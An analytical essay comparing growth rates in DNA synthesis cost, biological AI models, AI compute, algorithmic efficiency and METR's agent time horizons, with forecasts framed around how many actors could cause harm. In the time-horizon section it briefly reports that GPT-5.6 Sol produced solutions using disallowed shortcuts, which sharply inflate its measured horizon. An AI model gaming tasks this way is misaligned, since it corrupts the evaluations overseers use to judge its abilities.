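Cheaper DNA synthesis has changed what laboratories do. In 2003, a gene of 1,500 base pairs cost about $6,000, at $4 a base pair. At Twist's lowest price it costs $105, which is within the budget of a student project. Cheaper sequencing has had similar effects. Kenny Beckman, who directs a sequencing facility at the University of Minnesota, told The Scientist that researchers can now check a gene edit by sequencing the entire genome for about the same price as the older test of a single spot (*High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*).

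Further price cuts matter less. Halving the price of that gene again would save about $50, less than a few hours of a technician's time costs. The fall from $6,000 to $105 probably brought in many new users, but another fall of the same proportion, to about $2, would bring in far fewer.

Synthetic DNA is already a tiny part of the cost of a large project. Carlson considers a new product that costs $50 million to develop, including $50,000 for DNA. Cutting the DNA cost a hundredfold, to $500, would reduce the total by about 0.1%. Most of the money goes to increasing production and turning a laboratory result into something customers will buy. He argues that in smaller projects, too, most of the cost comes from putting the DNA into an organism and testing the result.

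Another limit is knowing which DNA sequences to write. In 2018 Carlson observed that even the most sophisticated genetic circuits (sets of genes that control one another) in industry had only a handful of components. Their designers relied largely on rules of thumb instead of quantitative models. A laboratory can work around this by building and screening many variants, but that requires more testing as well as more DNA. Leake noted that building a pathway of 5,000 to 50,000 base pairs could take more than half a year.

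Drug research provides the longest test of whether cheaper tools lead to cheaper results. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold in total. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, chemists learned to make hundreds of times more candidate molecules per person, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

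Scannell and colleagues suggest four causes of the decline in drug research productivity. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of effective older ones, regulators have become more cautious, companies add staff and spending too readily, and researchers overrate brute-force screening of molecules against a single biological target. The last cause is the most relevant to cheap DNA. If a company tests a thousand times more candidates with a method that is worse at predicting what will work in patients, it may find no more drugs than before. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, found that the decline had stopped around 2010.

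The drug record rules out a general rule that results improve in proportion as tools get cheaper. For six decades, tools got cheaper while the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell. Eroom's law does not supply a doubling time for biological danger, however, because someone trying to cause harm does not need a regulator's approval or a product better than existing medicines. Whether such people can succeed is a separate question.

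### AI models for biology

If design is the bottleneck, AI could matter more than another fall in the price of DNA. Protein language models learn patterns from the sequences of known proteins and can propose new proteins. More specialised models predict particular properties of a protein, such as its shape. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) has grown for the largest models of each kind.

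Epoch AI estimates that training compute for protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021, doubling about every six months. For specialised models it has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every 11 months. Both estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 18 and 17 models respectively. The range for specialised models runs from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year, or a doubling time from seven years down to four months. When Epoch AI counted the ten largest models at each date instead of the four largest, the ranges for both kinds of model included a decline in compute.

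Growth had been faster before. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* put it at 8- to 10-fold a year over the preceding six years, or one doubling every four months. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found that most of this growth came between 2017 and 2021 and that a slowdown followed. As with sequencing, a forecast based on the fastest period would have badly overestimated later growth.

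The number of biological AI models is also a poor measure of progress. Villalobos and Atanasov had information on just over 360, while Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) lists 1,196 released since September 2024. Epoch AI's project covered more categories and used language models to search about 34,000 papers, so much of the increase may come from a more thorough search. At least 253 of the 1,196 are adaptations of existing models.

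Access to models can spread faster than training compute grows. Developers of about 23% of the listed models released the trained model for anyone to download, and copying it costs almost nothing. The price of training these models therefore doesn't limit who can use them.

Epoch AI's 2026 report concludes that a shortage of good data limits biological AI more than a shortage of compute does. The largest training runs for biological models are still about a hundred times smaller than those of the leading general-purpose models, so they have room to grow, but more compute cannot replace missing measurements. The most widely used source of training data is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures mostly determined by experiment. Training compute can double in six months without doubling the supply of such experiments or the number of new designs that a laboratory can make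 and test.

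## The growth of computing power and efficiency behind AI

The computing power used to train an AI model depends on how much its developer spends and how much computation a dollar buys (chip price-performance). The model's capabilities also depend on algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. Researchers have found that chip price-performance doubles in about two years, as the 2018 draft assumes. Spending and training compute double in well under a year, and by most estimates so does algorithmic efficiency.

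The table lists recent estimates. The hardware, spending and training compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, and from Epoch AI's supporting studies. The efficiency estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

| Input | Growth in one year | Range | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
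| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 1.36 to 1.66 | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.5 | 2.1 years | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | not given | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 times | not given | 6.6 months | not given |
| Training compute | 5 times | 4 to 6 | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
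| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | about 8 months | 2012–2023 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, except the one for efficiency, which is a 95% interval. The length of training runs also doubles about every two years, but it will soon reach a practical limit. Chip price-performance is therefore the only lasting input that fits the two-year assumption.

### Chip prices and "Huang's law"

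Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. If the number of actors doubled at the central rate, the median date in the base case of 100 actors would be 14 years away, or 12 to 18 years away across the 90% range.

Computing performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, a doubling time of about 12 years. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. For the chips that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.1 years.

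"Huang's law" is the looser claim that graphics chips improve much faster than Moore's law. The 2018 draft puts the rate at four to ten times a year, which Epoch AI's comparison of two NVIDIA chips does not support. The GB300, on sale from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, which is growth of 1.8 times a year. Fourfold yearly growth would have produced a 260,000-fold gain. Epoch AI's measure does not count the extra operations a chip can do by using shorter, less precise numbers. Counting them would raise the gain to 800-fold, or 2.1 times a year, if the newer chip used numbers a quarter as long.

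The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, again one doubling every 1.7 years. Most of this improvement came from newer chips that cost more but do far more work. Older chips got only a little cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The higher price of a single chip also matters for arguments about access, although someone who rents computing time avoids that outlay.

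Some buyers also can't get the best prices. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, but that calculation uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google designed the chip mainly for its own use and for rental, so an outside customer would pay more.

### Training compute and the money behind it

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The 3.5 months in the 2018 draft is almost certainly an earlier version of the same estimate. Growth has since slowed. If it had continued at that pace for the next eight years, training compute would have increased about 300 million times, compared with about 400,000 times at today's rate of fivefold a year.

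Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, examined 123 models and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. A two-year doubling time would therefore have described AI training fairly well in the earlier period, when training compute roughly kept pace with hardware. Epoch AI later extended the record to May 2024 and estimated growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010, a doubling time of 5.9 months. Its estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 alone ranged from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, so two years of data were too few to estimate the growth rate precisely.

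Training compute is the product of the money spent and the computation each dollar buys, so the two growth rates add, as they did for the number of actors and the danger per actor:

1/D(training compute) = 1/D(spending) + 1/D(price-performance)

If spending doubles every 6.6 months and price-performance doubles every 20.9 months, training compute doubles every 5.0 months. This is close to the measured 5.2 months, although the estimates cover different periods. By this calculation, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute and better chips account for about one quarter.

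If the leading companies increase their spending 3.5-fold each year while a small group's budget stays the same, that group falls further behind the frontier even though its money buys more computation. A forecaster therefore can't apply the 5.2-month doubling time to the number of actors.

Spending growth shows no clear sign of slowing so far. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found that the cost of training the largest models was growing 2.8-fold a year, slower than the newer estimate of 3.5. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short studies, Josh You estimates that total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, not just training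 them.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

A method that lets a developer reach the same performance with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the computing budget. Researchers call the product of training compute and this efficiency gain "effective compute".

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made the best-known early estimate of efficiency gains, measuring how much computation a developer needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, according to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026). For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, with a range of about five to 14 months.

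There are two main ways to estimate how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit an equation relating performance to compute and release date across many models, then calculate how much compute a year's progress replaces. Anson Ho describes both in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

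Both methods have little data to work with, since companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top score on each test. The line-drawing method can also give absurd results when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. Extrapolated over a year, that difference implies that efficiency improves more than 200 million-fold.

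Ho's equation assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. If companies with better methods also train larger models, the equation can attribute the effect of better methods to model size, or the reverse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. With updated data, Ho's 95% range is 1.5 to 64 times a year, or a doubling time of two to 21 months.

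Recent estimates are higher but no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, puts several tests on one scale and estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, with a range of two to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60. A commenter on the forum copy of that paper objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods, so later models looked exceptionally efficient by comparison.

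Ho's own best guess is a factor of about ten per year, with an 80% range of two to 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

### How much depends on scale

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the modest differences in their design could explain such a gap.

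Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting the model during training, and measured how much compute each version needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. The experiments also covered the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which many earlier language models used, to the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 that most now use. All the improvements together, including this switch, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

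The gap narrowed when researchers trained models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the two curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and its benefit also depends on scale. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

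If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade for a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by modern standards. That is a doubling every 2.3 years, slower than the improvement in chips over the same period.

Their result also means that the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the model used for comparison. Compared with an LSTM, a series of ever-larger modern Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year, even without new inventions, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size. Compared with a slightly older Transformer, the same series gains nothing after an initial factor of two. One old invention and a growing budget can therefore produce what looks like steady exponential progress.

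The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10^17 operations to models trained with about 100,000 times as many. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total considerably. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which scale alone does not explain well. He thinks better training data caused much of the improvement.

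Patel and Han (2026) tested that explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they increased compute efficiency 1.57-fold a year, a doubling time of 18 months. Patel and Han caution that many gains may appear only in larger models, and that large models may benefit less from carefully filtered text. The text sources they tested mostly draw on the same archive of web pages, so further filtering will eventually run out of material.

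Commercial models show a similar split between large and small. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Training compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold over that period, while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold. By the end, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest test score needed one-fiftieth of the compute. Efficiency matters most to those who follow the frontier at lower cost, although part of that saving may depend on methods that individual companies keep secret.

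### Effective compute at the frontier and behind it

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, and its doubling time follows from the same rule:

1/D = 1/5.2 + 1/7.6, so D = 3.1 months

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a similar calculation in *From AGI to ASI*. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for chip price-performance, 2.5 for investment and 3 for efficiency, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10.

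The next table repeats the calculation for several estimates of efficiency. The last column shows what it would cost in five years to match a model that costs $100 million to train today, if chip price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Basis for the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute at the frontier doubles in | Cost of matching the $100 million model |
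|---|---|---|---|
| No further improvement | none | 5.2 months | $14 million |
| Small models, Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 4.0 months | $1.4 million |
| Reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 3.5 months | $330,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 times | 3.1 months | $56,000 |
| Ho's guess in 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 months | $140 |

The choice between the disputed efficiency estimates changes the doubling time at the frontier by a factor of only about 2.5, because training compute grows quickly in every row, but it changes the cost of catching up by a factor of about 100,000. A poor estimate of efficiency therefore matters much less in forecasts of the most advanced models than in forecasts of how many people could train a dangerous one.

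The lowest costs in the table are probably too low. If efficiency gains are smaller in smaller training runs, the same saving becomes harder to repeat as the budget falls. Some measured savings also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The usual estimates leave out the cost of building the larger model.

Most people who use a model do not train it, so the cost of running a model may matter more than the cost of training it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a fixed test score has recently fallen faster, by a factor of five to 13 a year, partly because suppliers compete.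 A cost that falls fourfold a year halves every six months. If the number of actors doubled every six months, the median date in the base case would be five years away. That would also require everyone who could pay for the model to be able to obtain it and use it for harm.

Adding growth rates assumes that the factors are independent, which the experiments call into question. Patel and Han's separate gains from text and recipes multiply to 44-fold, but the newest text and recipe together gave only about 15-fold. A larger problem is that efficiency gains may depend on growing compute. Under the usual calculation, efficiency would keep improving at its old rate even if training compute stopped growing. But if 88% of past gains needed growing compute and only the remaining 12% continued, a doubling time of 11 months would become almost eight years. A new invention as important as the Transformer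 could interrupt that slowdown.

### What can keep growing

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could train models in 2030 with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If it grew only 2.5 times a year, as sales of computing power are growing now, it would increase about a hundredfold in five years. Which rate holds depends mainly on whether a few companies can keep raising their spending and taking a larger share of the chips.

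*AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) puts this year's AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases, power contracts and maintenance. By one measure, money is already tight. In June, Isabel Juniewicz calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026, a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies can borrow or raise more, but not at this rate for long. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029.

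The leading AI developers can expand their computing power faster than chip production grows only until they are using most of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can rise about three- to fivefold at most. Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that their growth would then depend on total production. Growth in chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. Developers must also divide their chips between training models and running them for customers, and Epoch AI finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than supply.

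Longer training runs can't make up the difference. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and sees economic reasons not to make them longer. If run length stopped growing and everything else stayed on trend, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of five, doubling every 6.5 months.

Power supply has not yet stopped the expansion. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's use, and companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The pace may soon slow. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the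 doubling time over that period would be about 11 months.

Efficiency gains are limited by the supply of research staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about every ten months since late 2022. Companies cannot hire at that pace indefinitely, so research effort can keep growing as fast only if AI can take over the extra work.

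Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and each chip does more and more work on the tasks AI already performs. By his central estimate, each doubling of research effort has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency. Any figure above one meets the condition on efficiency, because the gain provides more than the next round of research requires. But the 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true figure could be below one.

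Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, a figure he says is not a probability. Lasting acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The disputed efficiency rate therefore matters more than his other inputs combined. His model also omits any limits on progress from the compute needed for training or for researchers' experiments. Ho thinks such limits make runaway progress less likely, though still possible.

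AI is already doing more of the research. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. Results have grown more slowly than use. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* estimates that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year, doubling every six months. In the same collection, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

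## Measured growth in what AI systems can do

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Compute and efficiency are inputs to AI, and their growth rates do not show how much more a system can do. METR's estimates of the time horizon's doubling time are all about seven months or less, far below two years. But the horizons of the newest agents are very uncertain, and there is no simple way to convert a horizon into a level of danger.

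### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores the result of each task. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one that takes human programmers about eight hours. They have to speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics processors, without breaking the tool's existing functions.

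METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

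AI agents get the same instructions, and METR runs each agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task and p is the agent's chance of completing it, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α measures the agent's ability, and β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). METR also reports an 80% horizon, which was about a fifth as long in its original data. That ratio implies a β of about 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 20% of five-hour tasks and 4% of 40-hour tasks.

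The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time. A rough check with only two models gives nearly the same doubling time as METR's line. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in 2025. That 1,500-fold increase is 10.6 doublings in six years, or one every 6.8 months. If the horizon had doubled every two years, it would have reached 16 seconds by 2025.

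The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

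This pattern limits how much METR learns from running an agent on the same task again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. The precision of a horizon therefore depends much more on the number of different tasks than on the number of runs.

The curve also records only whether an agent finished a task, not where it went wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that reading the curve as a steady chance of failure per hour of work requires the extra assumption that the early part of a long task behaves like a short task, and that assumption failed in a controlled test.

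### From seven months to 3.6

METR published its first estimate in March 2025, using 170 tasks. In January 2026 it released a revised suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The table compares the doubling times from the two suites and includes confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
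| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused the oldest models' original horizons instead of retesting them. The best comparison is for models from 2023 onwards, where the doubling time fell from 5.4 months to 4.3.

Most of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the revised suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower values for the early models and higher values for the recent ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them. The two suites also share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out, so the second estimate does not independently confirm the first.

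On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The new figure, equal to about 110 days, is weak evidence that growth has sped up again. It lies inside the interval that METR gave in January for models from 2023 onwards. It also matches the original suite's 109 days for models from 2024 onwards, and is slower than the revised suite's 89 days. The evidence against a seven-month doubling time for recent models has grown since March 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed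 a doubling every four months, but that was a later estimate for recent models only.

Results on the open-ended tasks were less impressive. In one task, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

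Models are clearly improving at this work, but two grades a year apart aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and there are few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends to remain hard to establish for work without a checkable answer. Whether answers can be checked matters for extrapolation because AI companies have driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning. This training method rewards a model for correct answers, so it is harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct.

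### Too few long tasks

Measuring a horizon of several days requires tasks that take people several days, and METR has few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the revised suite take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. The November suite includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are also estimates.

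The uncertainty in time-horizon estimates grew as the agents improved. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of the second interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally but doesn't doubt that the model had improved. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

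In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours on the revised suite are unreliable. For example, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if solutions that used disallowed shortcuts count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The two estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings, which would take over 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

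Smaller choices also matter. When METR moved its tests to different software, the horizon of GPT-4o on the same tasks fell by a third and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by a third, though both changes were within the margin of error. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models and barely affected older ones. The correction lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%. That is only a third of a doubling, but an error that affects new models more than old ones also changes the slope of the trend.

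Another weakness of the 80% horizons is that an agent's horizon can fall when the agent gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, as METR (2026) acknowledges. METR's curve has only two parameters for each agent, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. Improvement on long tasks flattens the curve, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks.

### What happens when the human times are wrong

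METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, so its times understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, equal to one to two months of progress at the latest rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis.

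An error changes the slope of the trend line only if it grows or shrinks with task length. An error that affects every task equally shifts the whole line.

Such an error is plausible because the human times for long tasks rely on estimates. Suppose the human times are correct for one-hour tasks but three times too long for 40-hour tasks. An agent that appears to progress from one hour to 40 has then reached only about 13 hours. That is 3.7 doublings instead of 5.3, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 5.1 months. If the estimates for long tasks are instead three times too short, the true doubling time is 2.8 months.

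METR ran into this problem in its original paper when it calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems with estimated human times. The trend was again exponential but had a shorter doubling time, which METR attributed to annotators underestimating how long the easier problems take. If more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test, the effect would be the opposite. They would finish those tasks faster than a typical expert, so the tasks would look too short and real progress would be faster than the chart shows.

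None of these errors would make two years a reasonable estimate. For the doubling time to be 24 months rather than 3.6, the apparent growth from one hour to 40 hours would have to be only 0.8 of a doubling instead of 5.3, which would mean that the 40-hour tasks really take people less than two hours.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A constant doubling time suggests steady progress only if going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as hard for an AI agent as going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks.

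METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a curve that never falls and whose shape they fitted to the data. Their more elaborate version also allows each task's difficulty to differ from what its length predicts. They fitted both versions to some groups of tasks and tested the predictions on the rest. Both did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy.

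The fitted difficulty is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it barely rises, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. When the leading models' horizons rose from four minutes to 15, almost two doublings, the models improved much less than the chart suggests. Understanding AI's remark that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could is therefore true only if "harder" means longer.

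Despite this finding, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's trend. The corrected horizons differ mainly for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and the strongest models are almost unaffected. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on their own scale, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its horizons are poor estimates of human time.

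The larger worry is tasks longer than a day, where there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, horizons could jump from one to the other with little real improvement. A steep rise in difficulty could instead make steady improvement look like stagnation.

The shape of the trend is also disputed. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and would have had to guess the ceiling. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the revised data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different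 forecasts. A good exponential fit over a few years therefore does not show that the doubling time will stay constant over the next few years.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as a temperature scale does. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. On this view, "twice as capable" has no clear meaning. This is a fair objection to treating a horizon as a quantity of capability, but forecasters can still ask when agents will complete tasks of a particular length.

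### From an hour to a month of work

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a month of work as 167 hours. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. The next table uses the threshold rule, which multiplies the number of doublings by the doubling time, to calculate how long it takes to reach a one-month horizon from one hour and from a 40-hour week.

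| Doubling time | From one hour to a month | From 40 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.2 years | 7 months |
| 4.3 months | 2.6 years | 9 months |
| 7 months | 4.3 years | 14 months |
| 2 years | 15 years | 4.1 years |

A forecaster who assumed a two-year doubling time for an agent with a one-hour horizon would be wrong by more than a decade if METR's recent rates continued. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. At that doubling time, its successors would have had a horizon of less than two hours by November 2026, but METR reported a horizon of about a working week that month.

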